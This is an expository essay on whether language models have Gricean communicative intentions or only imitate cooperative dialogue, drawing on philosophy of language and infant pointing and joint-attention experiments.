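# Whether language models acquire communicative intentions or only the surface forms of cooperative dialogue

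## What a communicative intention is

A communicative intention is a speaker's intention for her listener and herself both to know that she wants the listener to know, do or feel something. For example, two dinner guests might have empty glasses. One asks the host for more wine. The other thinks asking is rude, so she puts her glass where the host will see it and goes on talking. Both want the host to know that their glass is empty, and both hope he will fill it. Only the guest who asks has a communicative intention, because she also wants him to know that she wants this, while the other would be embarrassed if he worked it out.

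The distinction comes from the philosophy of language, and developmental psychologists later used it to ask what infants are doing when they point. It now also applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which ask questions and clear up confusion using the same words people do. People who talk usually want their listeners to understand them, and they rely on their listeners to recognize this. A model trained on people's text might acquire all or part of that aim, or only the wording that goes with it.

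### Grice's analysis

The philosopher Paul Grice began *Meaning* (1957) with two uses of the verb "to mean". Spots on the skin mean measles, and nobody can add "but he hasn't got measles" without contradicting the first claim. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, but one can add that it isn't, because the conductor made a mistake. Grice called the measles kind natural meaning and the bus-bell kind, where somebody means something by the rings, nonnatural meaning.

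Grice first rejected a causal theory, on which a sign has nonnatural meaning if conditioning has given it a tendency to produce some belief or attitude in an audience. People have learned to conclude that a man putting on a tail coat is off to a dance, but his putting it on does not nonnaturally mean that he is. The theory also explains, at best, what a sign means in general, and not what a particular speaker means by it on a particular occasion. This objection is now relevant to language models, whose sentences have regular effects on readers because of long exposure to usage. If Grice is right, these effects do not settle whether anybody meant anything by the sentences.

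Grice developed his own account through a series of counterexamples. Suppose someone leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective will suspect that man. He intends to produce a belief, but he has not told the detective anything, so a speaker must at least want the listener to recognise the intention. Even this is not enough, because when Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead, and presumably wants her to see that he wants this, but he has shown her the fact without telling her.

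Grice shows what is missing by comparing a photograph with a drawing. If you show Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X, he will draw the same conclusion as if he had found it lying in the room. If you draw him the same scene, the effect depends on whether he thinks you are informing him or just doodling. Grice therefore says that a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends it to produce an effect in a listener, and intends the listener's recognition of that intention to help produce it. The effect can be an action as well as a belief. A policeman who waves a car to a stop relies on the driver recognising what he wants, whereas one who stands in its way does not. Grice also required that the recognition give the listener a reason to respond, not merely cause the response. If a man automatically blushed whenever he recognised that a certain grunt was intended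 to make him blush, the grunt would still mean nothing.

Later philosophers adjusted the definition. Moore, in *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, adopts a version on which a speaker S means something by an utterance x exactly when there is a hearer H for whom these conditions hold:

1. S intends x to get a particular response from H.
2. S intends H to recognise the intention in (1).
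3. S does not intend to deceive H about either of these intentions.

This drops Grice's demand that recognition of the intention help produce the response, so Herod now counts as communicating. The ban on deception answers objections by the philosophers P. F. Strawson and Stephen Schiffer. The wine glass example can be changed to show the sort of case they had in mind. The guest now lets the host catch her moving the glass, while pretending not to notice him watching. She wants him to see that she wants wine, but she hides her wish that he see it, so she still hasn't asked him for any.

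Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, describe the same structure in terms that many psychologists now use. A communicator has an informative intention, to inform an audience of something, and a communicative intention, to inform the audience of that informative intention. The listener understands once he recognises what the speaker wants him to believe. Whether he believes it depends on how far he trusts her. Wilson and Sperber also use the example of an empty glass, and in their version a guest who waves the glass at her host, or stares at it meaningfully, communicates as fully as one who speaks.

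A communicative intention need not be a conscious plan. Grice thought that explicitly formulated intentions were comparatively rare in talk. Ordinarily we assume a speaker intends what her words normally convey, and we use the context to settle doubts. If a man calls for a "pump" at a fire, for example, we assume he does not want a bicycle pump. This works well enough between people, but it helps little with a language model, because a good imitator would also produce the usual words in a fitting context.

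### Three layers in one act of pointing

Pointing is a simple case of the problem because a pointing finger has almost no content of its own. In *A New Look at Infant Pointing*, Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski (2007) imagine two people walking down a street and talking about the weather. One of them stops and points towards a bicycle leaning against a tree. Without more context, his companion cannot tell whether he means the bicycle, its seat, its colour or the metal, or why he is pointing. He might be pointing because she has been looking for a bicycle like that to buy, because he wants her to steal it, or because it belongs to her ex-boyfriend, who must be nearby.

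Tomasello and his co-authors distinguish three intentions. The referential intention is that the recipient attend to a particular thing. The social intention is what the communicator ultimately wants, which is for the recipient to know, do or feel something. The communicative intention connects the two. It is that both people know together that the communicator wants this from the recipient. Without it, the recipient would have no reason to ask why the communicator drew attention to the thing. For example, a woman on a park bench who leans back because she is tired may uncover a tree behind her, and the man beside her will see the tree and infer nothing from it. If she leans back and points at the tree insistently, he starts to wonder why she wants him to look.

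To work out why someone is pointing, the recipient draws on their common ground, which is what the two people know together and can rely on when interpreting each other. Both must know that they share this knowledge. Suppose the companion in the street has been thinking about special tyres for her own bicycle but has told nobody, and the bicycle by the tree has exactly those tyres. She will dismiss the idea that the man is pointing at the tyres, because he cannot know that she needs them. If he had secretly read her diary, he would know, but the pointing would still fail because she would not know that he knew.

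The guest who places her glass where the host will see it has two of the three layers, since she wants him to attend to the glass and to fill it. She deliberately leaves out the communicative intention. Tomasello and colleagues call this hidden authorship, and they take the effort it requires as a sign that a communicative intention is normally part of the act. Adults often hide their authorship to be polite. One- and two-year-olds seemingly never do, which is one reason it remains unclear whether infants who point have the full communicative intention or a simpler forerunner of it.

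### How developers make a conversational model

Developers build a conversational language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's initially random parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical applications. Developers then finetune it on example dialogues and on instructions paired with good responses. The next stage is preference training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the model generates several responses to a prompt, people rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ranking. The developers then train the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with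 a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Another language model can replace the human raters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of one such sequence in *Olmo 3*. Training the base version of their larger model took about 47 days, on more than five trillion tokens, and the later stages took about nine days. They also included instruction examples in the last part of base training, so even a base model may have been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text before finetuning.

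### Three accounts of one sentence

Suppose a customer looks at a blue jacket and a green one, then tells a shopping assistant built on a language model to order "the jacket". The model writes, "Did you mean the blue one?"

On the imitation account, the model reproduces the wording of cooperative dialogue without aiming at the customer's understanding. The sentence is a likely continuation because questions like it follow ambiguous requests in human conversation and raters tend to like them. The customer's understanding plays no part in producing it. Barolo (2026) expresses the idea behind this account in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers, which says that language models have mapped the statistical distribution of human language but have not understood a word of it in the way people do. The guide assumes this and does not set out to test it. The claim also describes how models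 learn, and a system could in principle acquire aims by learning statistics.

The result-seeking account also credits the model with an aim, but the aim is an outcome, such as a completed order or the kind of answer that earned a high reward in training, and the customer is a means to it. Bates, Camaioni and Volterra proposed in 1975 that infants who point at things they want are similarly using the adult as a tool for getting them. A result-seeking model would have no reason to ask its question if the order could go through without the customer understanding anything.

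The understanding-seeking account holds that the model aims for the customer to understand it, in addition to any other outcome. It asks its question so that she will see it wants to know which jacket she meant, and so that both of them will know which one they are talking about. If she misread the question and the right jacket ended up in the order by luck, a model of this kind would still try to clear up the misunderstanding, as two-and-a-half-year-olds do in one experiment that Tomasello and colleagues cite.

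A single sentence cannot show which account is true, and the second and third accounts differ less than they seem to. The guest who asks for wine may care about the host's understanding only because it will get her some. On Grice's analysis she still means something, because she intends to get the wine by having the host recognise what she wants. Similarly, a model that pursued only a reward would have a communicative intention in Grice's sense if it pursued that reward by getting the customer to recognise its intention. The understanding-seeking account demands more. It is closer to Csibra's (2010) gloss, in *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy*, that a communicator would not be satisfied with the outcome unless the addressee had recognised the intention. So evidence that a model seeks results would count against the understanding-seeking account without showing that the model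 has no communicative intentions.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Someone who overhears a conversation on a train can work out what the speakers mean without wanting to tell them anything. Whether a model recognises a speaker's intention is therefore a separate question from whether it has any of its own. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested recognition with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. In all six models tested, the probe could distinguish whether people who shared something wanted it recognised or evaluated, but three of the models did not act on the difference by default. Recognising an intention and responding to it must therefore be distinct abilities, and neither amounts to wanting the person to understand something. Recognition can also be partial, as in Csibra's example of a foreign speaker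 who is plainly trying to tell us something, though we have no idea what.

Most of the debate about whether models have intentions towards a listener has been about whether their output means anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that they don't, on the grounds that communicative intentions are needed to fix which linguistic conventions govern a word on a given occasion. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) sets out the same Gricean link between meaning and intention but concludes that the output is meaningful. Part of the disagreement must be about how much such an intention requires. Moore thinks it requires fairly little, because someone can point at a thing intending the hearer to look at it, and intending him to recognise this, without having any concept of belief. If that is right, a model would not need an adult's grasp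 of other minds to qualify, though it would still need the intention.

Theorists of human communication disagree about whether it depends on cooperative motives. Tomasello and colleagues trace communication to motives of helping and sharing, and to a mutual assumption that both parties will make an honest effort to get the message across. Grosse, Moll and Tomasello (2010), in *21-Month-olds understand the cooperative logic of requests*, extend that assumption even to asking for things. Wilson and Sperber reply that cooperation in Grice's sense is common but not essential, since a self-interested or deceptive speaker also wants her audience to find her words worth attending to. A lie works only if the listener recognises what the liar is telling him, so a liar can have a communicative intention without a cooperative motive. A model could also be helpful without a communicative intention, because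 preference training rewards answers that raters find useful, whether or not the model has any intention towards the reader.

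## Joint attention and common ground in infants

Pointing at a bicycle out of the blue, as in the earlier example, tells a companion almost nothing, but a familiar routine can make the meaning of a pointing gesture obvious. In *Infants use shared experience to interpret pointing gestures*, Liebal, Behne and colleagues (2009) describe a parent who walks into the kitchen and points at a child's backpack on the counter. If the parent has told the child every afternoon for two weeks to move the bag, the child knows at once to move it.

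Common ground also determines what kind of message a gesture conveys. In an example from Tomasello and colleagues, a man points out a set of keys to a woman. He is helping her if both know that she has lost her keys, but asking her to fetch them if both know that he has lost his. When people share enough common ground, they don't need to point, as when a dentist holds out her hand and her assistant puts the right instrument in it.

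Tomasello and his co-authors therefore define cooperative communication as a signal combined with the intentions described earlier, the common ground in which the recipient finds the communicator's reason, and a cooperative motive. That motive is to help by informing, to ask for help, or to share a feeling. Joint attention provides the most direct kind of common ground, because both people perceive the same thing and know that they do. Strangers can also have common ground because they belong to the same community.

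Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues call the skills and motives behind joint attention "shared intentionality". In *Understanding and sharing intentions* (2005), they propose that taking part in activities with shared goals and intentions is the crucial difference between human cognition and that of other species. But a one-year-old could respond correctly to a pointing gesture without sharing a goal or intention, for example by looking where the finger points and grabbing whatever is there. To find out what infants understand, experimenters have had to keep the adult's signal the same and vary what she and the infant had done together.

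### Which toy is new to the adult

Tomasello and Haberl (2003), in *Understanding Attention*, tested whether infants keep track of what an adult has experienced. Each infant played with two adults and two unfamiliar toys, for about a minute per toy. One adult then left the room, and the infant and the other adult played with a third toy. When the first adult came back, she looked towards all three toys on a tray, exclaimed "Wow!" and asked the infant to give "it" to her. Her gaze did not show which toy she meant. To choose the third toy, the infant had to know that people get excited about new things and that this toy was new to the returning adult, though no longer new to the infant. In a control condition, the first adult stayed in the room and watched from two or three metres away while the infant played with the third toy.

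The 18-month-olds, 12 in each condition, chose the third toy more often than chance when the adult had been away, and more often than the control group did. The results at 12 months were weaker. Tomasello and Haberl doubled the sample to 24 infants per condition and still found no difference between the conditions, because infants in the control group also tended to choose the third toy, perhaps because they preferred the last toy they had seen. The researchers therefore ran a second study with 48 new infants, in which the adult missed the first toy instead of the third. This time the conditions differed, but only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone. The best evidence comes from comparing the two studies, since the infants' choices shifted towards whichever toy the adult had missed.

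Moll, Carpenter and Tomasello later wrote in *Fourteen-month-olds know what others experience only in joint engagement* (2007) that both age groups had "reliably" handed over the new toy. This is too strong for the 12-month-olds, many of whom only touched a toy or kept one in the first study instead of handing one over. Tomasello and Haberl more cautiously conceded that infants might know only that people are keener to explore things they have not seen. Even if so, the infants must have kept track of what the adult had seen.

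Moll and Tomasello (2007) then asked what an infant has to witness to count a toy as familiar to an adult. In one condition, the adult played with the first two toys together with the infant, looking back and forth between toy and infant. In another, she handled them alone while the infant watched. In the third, she only looked on from a distance while the infant played with somebody else. The 14-month-olds worked out which toy she was asking for only when she had played together with them. The 18-month-olds also did so when she had handled the toys alone, but neither age group did when she had only looked on. Failure to notice her does not explain this, since the infants looked at her for as long as they did when she joined in.

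The last result suggests another explanation for the problem with the 12-month-olds' results. The control adult in Tomasello and Haberl's first study also only watched while the infant played with the third toy. If young infants do not count watching as experiencing a toy, they may have thought the toy was new to her in both conditions.

Moll, Carpenter and Tomasello tested which part of playing together helps infants recognize which toys an adult knows. In their first study, the adult never touched the toys, but she commented on them and exchanged looks with the infant. The 14-month-olds, 28 in each condition, still gave her the toy she had missed. In the second study, she passed the toys back and forth with the assistant while the infant watched. The infants could see just as well that she knew these toys, but they no longer gave her the one she did not know. Apparently, they had to take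 part in the interaction themselves to recognize which toys she knew.

It is less clear why taking part helps. Sharing a toy may tell an infant something about the adult's mind, or it may only help the infant remember the toy. *Sharing Experiences in Infancy* (Moll, Pueschel and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which 7- and 9-month-olds took in an object more thoroughly when an adult looked back and forth between the object and the infant than when she looked back and forth between the object and the ceiling. So the infants who only watched may have understood that the adult was seeing the toys, but later forgotten which ones.

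A base model learns largely from texts and conversations in which it took no part, so it is in some ways like the infants who only watched. Their failure shows that sharing an experience with somebody can affect a learner differently from knowing what that person has experienced. It does not rule out learning by watching, because the 18-month-olds succeeded after watching the adult play alone.

### The same point from two different adults

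In the toy studies the adult asked for something without indicating it. Tomasello and colleagues describe a 2005 study of pointing itself by Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello. An adult hid a toy in one of two buckets and then pointed to the right one, and infants from 14 months found the toy. They did not find it in the control condition, where she held her hand in the same shape, with the finger towards the right bucket, but was absorbed in examining her wrist. They also failed when she gazed at the right bucket distractedly, but succeeded when she gazed at it communicatively. This means they were not ignoring the hand just because she was looking elsewhere. Behne and colleagues reported in 2012 that 12-month-olds mostly succeed in a similar hiding game.

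The control shows that a finger pointing in the right direction is not enough to guide the infants' search, but it does not show that they used common ground. As Liebal and colleagues point out, an infant who wants the toy may search wherever a gesture draws his attention, and a distracted adult's gesture may just be worse at drawing it. The infant would then be interpreting the point egocentrically, by what matters to him at that moment, without considering why the adult was pointing.

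Liebal and colleagues designed their tidying-up experiment to test this. An infant and an adult put toys into a basket together. When three toys were left, the adult secretly placed an extra object on the floor, and a second adult came in. This second adult had played with the infant earlier, but they had not tidied up together. Then one of the adults called the infant's name, said "There!" and pointed at the extra object for four seconds, looking back and forth between it and the infant. Each infant did this twice, once with each adult pointing.

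Among the thirty 18-month-olds, 14 put the object in the basket when their tidying partner pointed, and 8 did when the other adult pointed. Among the thirty 14-month-olds, the numbers were 11 and 5. In each age group, six infants tidied up for their partner but not for the other adult, and none did the reverse. The difference is statistically significant, but it depends on those six infants per group. More than half of the infants in each group didn't put the object away in either condition, which the researchers attributed to the distraction of someone coming in.

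The experiment isolates shared experience because the gesture, the words, the object and what the infant had just been doing were the same in both conditions. An infant who interpreted the point only in terms of their own activity would have kept tidying no matter who pointed. Shyness is also an unlikely explanation, because when the second adult pointed, 67 per cent of the 14-month-olds and 86 per cent of the 18-month-olds did something active with the object, such as picking it up, showing it to her or pointing at it themselves.

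In a harder version, each infant shared a different game with each of two adults. The infant did a puzzle with one adult, who could not find the last piece, and then tidied things into a basket with the other. An orange cardboard triangle that could have belonged to either game lay between them. To check that the adults gave nothing away, an observer who did not know the conditions watched every point, and could never tell which game it was about. Most of the 18-month-olds still put the triangle in the puzzle when their puzzle partner pointed, although they had just been tidying, and in the basket when their tidying partner pointed. The 14-month-olds' responses did not depend on who pointed. Liebal and her co-authors suspect that keeping track of two people and two new games overloaded the younger infants' memory.

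Some psychologists doubt that infants need to understand communication to do any of this. Onishi, Krehm and Vouloumanos (2014) list simpler explanations for the pointing studies, including that infants associate particular people with particular actions or objects, or follow simple rules of behaviour. An infant might think of the basket when one adult points and of the puzzle when the other does, without understanding what knowledge the infant shares with either adult. Liebal and colleagues reply that both adults were in the room when either of them pointed. This rules out an adult's mere presence as the trigger, but the infant is looking at the adult who points, and seeing her may bring her game to mind.

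A 2008 experiment by Moll, Richter and others offers better evidence against an explanation based on association. An adult and a 14-month-old shared one object in a special way several times on their way to the test room. When the adult later asked for "it" in front of three objects, the infant gave her that one. Infants did not do this if they had only watched the adult explore the object alone, although they could have associated her with it just as well. But this evidence does not come from the tidying task, and it concerns which object the adult meant, not what she wanted done with it.

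### Great apes in the hiding game

Great apes do badly in the hiding game that 14-month-olds can play. They often follow a human's pointing gesture to the right container, and they want the food, but they do not seem to conclude that the food is there. Liebal and colleagues think that infants understand the gesture as part of a game in which one person searches and the other helps, whereas apes do not create or use common ground in this way. If so, apes can identify what a person is pointing at without understanding why the person is pointing.

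Apes may instead fail because they do not expect anyone to tell them where food is, even when they share an activity with a human. They would then lack the assumption that communicators are being helpful, rather than common ground itself. Upbringing may also matter, since infants spend their first year among people who point things out to them every day, and most captive apes do not.

Other studies make the difference between the species look less sharp. Tomasello and Haberl cite experiments in which chimpanzees knew whether another chimpanzee could see a piece of food or had seen it shortly before. Keeping track of what others have seen is therefore not uniquely human, and it does not by itself produce cooperative communication. Tomasello and Haberl suggest that infants are special because they understand attention, in the sense that a person can choose to focus on one of several things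 she sees. Some apes also point to get things from humans. Replying to the view that all early pointing is simple, Tomasello and colleagues accept that this kind of request may require only an understanding that others can make things happen.

These findings fit the view that cooperative communication has several parts, and that some can be present without the others. Chimpanzees seem to have some ability to track what others know, and some apes can use a gesture to get a result without seeing pointing as helpful information. A language model might also have some of these parts and lack others, so researchers would have to test each one separately.

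### What makes attention joint

The infant experiments rely on the difference between two people attending to something together and merely attending to it at the same time. Suppose two strangers in a waiting room notice that the clock has stopped, and each sees that the other has noticed. It would still be odd to say they were looking at it together, at least until one caught the other's eye and smiled.

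One account explains the difference by common knowledge. Two people attend jointly if each knows that both are attending, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. This captures the fact that nothing about their attention is hidden between them, but it would be very demanding for a one-year-old. Tomasello and colleagues use a simpler definition, in which two people know something together when both know that they both know it, and set aside the philosophical debate about mutual knowledge. Even under this definition, the infant would have to know something about what an adult knows of the infant's own knowledge. The waiting room example also suggests that joint attention may take more than common knowledge, because the strangers could have common knowledge before either of them smiled.

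Other philosophers, including John Campbell, treat joint attention as a basic relation between two people and an object that cannot be reduced to each person's separate mental states. On this view, an infant could attend jointly without reasoning about anyone's knowledge. The dissertation *The Nature of Joint Attention* examines a proposal of this kind, which bases joint attention on a primitive shared experience, and concludes that it is not conceptually sound. The view also does little to help psychologists decide whether a particular infant is attending jointly, since it does not specify what has to change in the infant for the relation to hold.

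Perhaps communication makes the difference. The smile in the waiting room makes the matter shared between the two strangers, and an infant who looks from a toy to her father and smiles seems to do the same. But this answer could be circular. A communicative intention, as defined earlier, is an intention that two people know something together. If joint attention required a full communicative intention, and infants needed joint attention to form one, it would be hard to see how they could develop either. One way to avoid the circle is to define communication minimally, as catching and directing another person's attention. An infant can do this by looking and responding, before she has any beliefs about what others believe.

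The disagreement may be partly about words. *A new look at joint attention and common knowledge* argues that researchers have been using one name for a cluster of different skills. It distinguishes levels that run from monitoring somebody's attention through common and mutual attention to shared attention, each with its own level of common knowledge. In *Capturing joint attention*, Sander, Çetinçelik and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of coding joint attention that come from different theories. They say researchers still lack an agreed definition and measure, which is one reason they know less than they would like about how joint attention is linked to language learning.

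In the tidying-up experiment, infants interpreted an adult's point differently depending on whether that adult had shared an activity with them. If jointness comes in levels, they could do this without knowing that the adult knew that they knew about the game. It would therefore be unfair to deny that a language model has common ground because it lacks endless layers of mutual knowledge, since one-year-olds presumably lack them too. But a model would need to do more than remember what somebody mentioned earlier, because the 14-month-olds treated experiences they had shared differently from ones they had only watched.

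### Sharing in the first months

Researchers also disagree about when infants begin to share experiences with others. Tomasello dates this to between 9 and 12 months, when infants start to show and point out objects, look to adults for guidance in unfamiliar situations and play simple games of give and take. He attributes the change to a new ability to understand thoughts such as "you want me to attend to this". Carpenter, Nagell and Tomasello followed infants from 9 to 15 months and found that these skills emerged rapidly, were correlated with one another and were all in place by 12 months. But because the study began at 9 months, it cannot rule out an earlier start.

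Infants are sociable long before this. By six to eight weeks they make eye contact, smile and coo at an adult, who responds in turn. If the adult suddenly stops responding, they become upset and try to get her to respond again. The psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen called this early exchange primary intersubjectivity, and he took it as evidence that infants are aware of other minds from birth. Vasudevi Reddy argues that it is already a form of joint attention, in which the infant herself is the object. In Reddy's view, a two-month-old who smiles coyly and turns away feels the adult's attention on her. In 1999 Tomasello objected that nothing is shared between minds until infants understand others as subjects of experience, which he thought happened at nine months. He has since accepted that these early exchanges are a foundation for nearly all human cooperation, but he still thinks joint attention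 depends on a new ability.

In their 2021 review, Moll and colleagues take a position between the two. They agree with Reddy that young infants share experiences, because older infants use the same looks and smiles to make attention joint. But they see no good evidence that a two-month-old thinks about how she appears to the adult. Mother and baby attend to each other, but not yet to a third thing.

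They also doubt that the change at nine months is sudden. In a large study by Striano and Bertin, many infants aged five to seven months already gave adults joint attentional looks. These looks became more common with age, and by nine months infants often smiled as they looked. Salter and Carpenter tested infants from six to ten months by producing interesting sights and sounds behind an experimenter's back. Some six-month-olds tried to engage her with looks and smiles. This became more frequent with age, but no month-to-month increase was statistically significant. That is consistent with gradual growth, although the study could have missed a small jump.

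Joint attention may be important even if it develops gradually. Joint attention at the age of one predicts later language ability, and infants who point things out to others at that age tend to understand beliefs better at four and a half. These are correlations, and few such studies have measured how infants interact in the first months. Children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, are unusually sociable and eager to make eye contact and smile. But they are less able to start joint attention or respond to it, and their language develops late and atypically. Moll and her co-authors suggest that part of their difficulty lies in moving from attending to a person to attending to things with that person. If they are right, a child can be good at friendly back-and-forth and still have trouble with the joint attention that gives a conversation its topic.

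## How infants show that they want to be understood

Most infants in Western cultures start pointing for other people at around their first birthday. Three-month-olds already extend an index finger, but apparently not to communicate. Tomasello and colleagues report parents' observations of three infants aged 11 to 14 months at home. The infants pointed at a window they wanted open, at the door their father was about to leave through, and at an object that had once hurt them. Adults point for similar reasons, but we can't tell from a parent's notes what an infant wants from the adult. An infant who points at the door may want her father to stay, to look at the door or to say something about leaving, or she may not be trying to tell him anything.

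The experiments with shared toys and tidying up tested how infants interpret an adult's signals. To find out what infants want when they signal to an adult, experimenters let an infant point or ask for something, vary the adult's reaction, and watch which reaction satisfies the infant. Similarly, if a customer asks for tea, receives coffee and asks again, we conclude that she did not want coffee.

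However, persistence alone does not show that someone wants to be understood. Around 60 to 70 per cent of captive chimpanzees point at food they cannot reach when a human is there to fetch it. If the human hands them something they like less, they keep pointing at the food they prefer, but they may want only the food. An experiment on communication therefore has to give the infant one thing she might want while withholding another. For example, the adult might pay attention to her without showing interest, or give her an object without understanding her. If she persists, she wanted more than she got.

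An infant may stop pointing because she is satisfied or because she has given up, so experimenters count repeated points at a single event separately from points at new events later in the session. An infant who points only once at a puppet may be satisfied, but one who stops pointing things out to a particular adult probably no longer expects much of a response from that adult.

### Four reactions to a pointing infant

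Psychologists usually distinguish imperative pointing, which infants use to get something, from declarative pointing, which they use to draw attention to something. Apes raised by humans and children with autism typically point imperatively but not declaratively, so declarative pointing may require an extra ability or motive. In typically developing children, both appear at around 12 months.

The psychologist Chris Moore (not the Moore who revised Grice's definition) and his colleagues doubt that 12-month-olds point declaratively. They think that infants of this age who seem to do so want the adult to react warmly to them, and that true declarative pointing begins at about 18 months. Their main evidence is that 12-month-olds often point at things the adult is already looking at, which would make no sense if they were trying to redirect her attention. But people also remark on a sunset to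 a friend who is already watching it, because they want to enjoy it together.

Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues (2004), in *Twelve-month-olds point to share attention and interest*, tested Moore's view against three others. Infants might be pointing only for themselves, they might want the adult to look at something, or they might want to share their attention and interest with her. In a pilot study, the researchers showed hand puppets to 23 German 12-month-olds. Whenever an infant pointed, an adult reacted for ten seconds in one of four ways:

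- **Joint attention:** She looked back and forth between the puppet and the infant and talked excitedly about the puppet, for example remarking that it was blue.
- **Face:** She looked only at the infant and talked excitedly about him, for example asking whether he had slept well.
- **Event:** She looked only at the puppet, in silence and without showing excitement.
- **Ignore:** She looked at neither and picked at her nails or rubbed her fingers.

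Each infant saw each of the adult's four reactions twice. Infants held their points for 3.07 seconds on average when the adult shared attention, compared with 2.22 seconds when she looked only at the puppet and 1.35 seconds when she ignored everything. The average when she talked about the infant was 2.16 seconds, which was not significantly different from when she shared attention. No other measure showed a significant difference. The researchers called these results "fairly weak" and mainly blamed the design, because the adult's behaviour changed after every trial, which made it hard to tell which reaction infants preferred, and some infants never pointed in one or more conditions.

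In the main study, each infant saw the adult react in only one way, over ten trials. The researchers tested 112 infants who, according to their parents, already pointed. They excluded 26 who did not point during the session and 11 others because of fussiness or experimenter error, which left 75 infants, with 18 to 20 in each condition. The infant faced a screen with curtained windows, two and a half metres away. A hidden assistant opened one curtain at a time and made a toy move or lights flash, too far away for the infant to expect to get them. The adult ignored the display until the infant pointed, and then reacted for ten seconds. The researchers recorded how many trials the infant pointed on, how often she pointed within a trial, how long she held each point, how quickly she began, and how often she looked at the adult's face before and after pointing.

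Infants pointed on more trials when the adult shared attention than in any other condition, but these infants pointed fewer times within each trial than the others did. They also held their points longer than infants in the Event and Ignore conditions, but not significantly longer than those in the Face condition, and the overall effect on duration narrowly missed significance. Infants looked at the adult's face most often when she only watched the display, perhaps because they were puzzled that she did not react. The groups did not differ reliably in how quickly they pointed or how often they looked at her beforehand.

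Liszkowski and his co-authors conclude that infants wanted the adult to share their attention and interest. One long point was enough when she did, but otherwise they tried again, and over the session they pointed things out to her less often. The difference in the number of trials in which infants pointed is the best evidence for this conclusion. The difference in repetition is harder to interpret, because an infant who holds one long point has less of the ten seconds left to make another. The researchers also said they had not known beforehand whether satisfied infants would stop pointing quickly or prolong their points, so either outcome could have counted as satisfaction.

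Infants pointed on fewer trials and repeated themselves more in the Face condition, where they had the adult's undivided attention, than in the joint attention condition. Moore's account predicts that they should be at least as happy in the Face condition. An observer who did not know the hypotheses found no significant difference in how emotional the adult was in these two conditions, so a lack of warmth does not explain the result. The researchers accept that infants also enjoyed being talked to, which may be why they held their points for an intermediate time in the Face condition. So Moore may be partly right about what infants want.

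A different learning account could still fit these results. Parents presumably often respond to pointing by looking at the thing and talking about it. Infants may have learned to expect this response without understanding that adults have attention that can be directed. An infant who expected the response would point again when it did not come, and would lose interest in an adult who never gave it. Liszkowski and his co-authors doubt that any learning account can easily explain the whole pattern, but this one seems to explain most of it.

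A 2007 follow-up, which Tomasello and colleagues describe, shows that infants care which object an adult attends to, as they should if they have a referential intention. The adult looked back and forth and spoke warmly, but sometimes about a different object close to the one the infant had pointed at. Infants then pointed again at the original object. When she had identified the right one, they went on sharing their interest with her. The researchers also had the adult identify the right object but respond with an unimpressed "Uh". Infants didn't repeat or prolong their points, but they pointed less for her over the session, apparently because they understood that she was not interested and gave up.

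### Pointing out what an adult needs

Infants who point at dancing puppets may want an adult to share their excitement, but this is a less likely reason for pointing at something dull, such as a hole punch. In *12- and 18-Month-Olds Point to Provide Information for Others*, Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues (2006) asked whether infants would point out a dull object to an adult who was looking for it.

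In the first experiment, an adult used a pen, glasses or a hairclip on her own, or played with a toy with the infant. She then dropped the object without noticing and looked around for it. Of the 25 infants aged 12 months, 88 per cent pointed at a dropped object at least once, as did 93 per cent of the 28 aged 18 months. A coder judged that 95 per cent of the points were informative, because the infants did not whine, reach or lean towards the object as they do when they want something. But the infants might have wanted to share the surprise of seeing something fall. They might also have been playing a naming game, because the adult asked where the object was after about five seconds.

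The second experiment, with 16 infants of each age, dealt with both possibilities. The adult used one of two objects, for example punching holes in some paper and putting it in a binder, while the other object lay on the table. On some trials she then accidentally knocked both objects to the floor, on others she absent-mindedly put them somewhere else, and on others an assistant moved them while she was away. In a fourth version nothing moved, but more of the objects she needed were behind a barrier, where only the infant could see them. She tried to repeat what she had been doing and searched for about 15 seconds before asking where the object was.

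The 12-month-olds pointed at the object the adult needed on 24 per cent of trials and at the other object on 9 per cent. The 18-month-olds did so on 35 and 10 per cent of trials. Four fifths of the points came before she asked her question, so the infants were not just answering it. Their most common recognisable word was "There!" They seldom reached for the object as they pointed, and seldom pointed or reached again once she had it back.

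If infants had pointed only because something fell or moved, they would have pointed at both objects equally often. But the adult had just picked up, named and used the object she needed, and the infants may have pointed at it because she had drawn their attention to it. They also pointed at neither object on most trials, so if they wanted to help, they often did not act on that wish.

In *Twelve-month-olds communicate helpfully and appropriately for knowledgeable and ignorant partners* (2008), Liszkowski, Carpenter and Tomasello varied what an adult had seen. Two objects were no longer in their usual place. The adult knew where one was, because she had put it aside or watched it fall, but she had not seen the other fall. When she began to search, 12-month-olds pointed more often at the object whose location she did not know. The infants knew where both objects were, so they must have taken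 account of what she had experienced. They may have tracked only what she had attended to, without understanding knowledge itself, and the 2006 study includes the same caveat about its own results. Even so, the infants chose what to point out according to what the adult needed.

### Giving information or asking for it

In *Infant Pointing*, a commentary on the paper by Tomasello and colleagues, Southgate, van Maanen and Csibra accept that infants' points refer to things and communicate something, but they disagree about the motive. A one-year-old rarely knows anything that an adult needs to hear, and it is unclear what she would gain from thinking about an object with somebody. But she has a lot to learn, so Southgate and colleagues propose that infants point to ask questions. On this view, infants want the adult to name the thing, show how it works or tell them whether it is good or bad.

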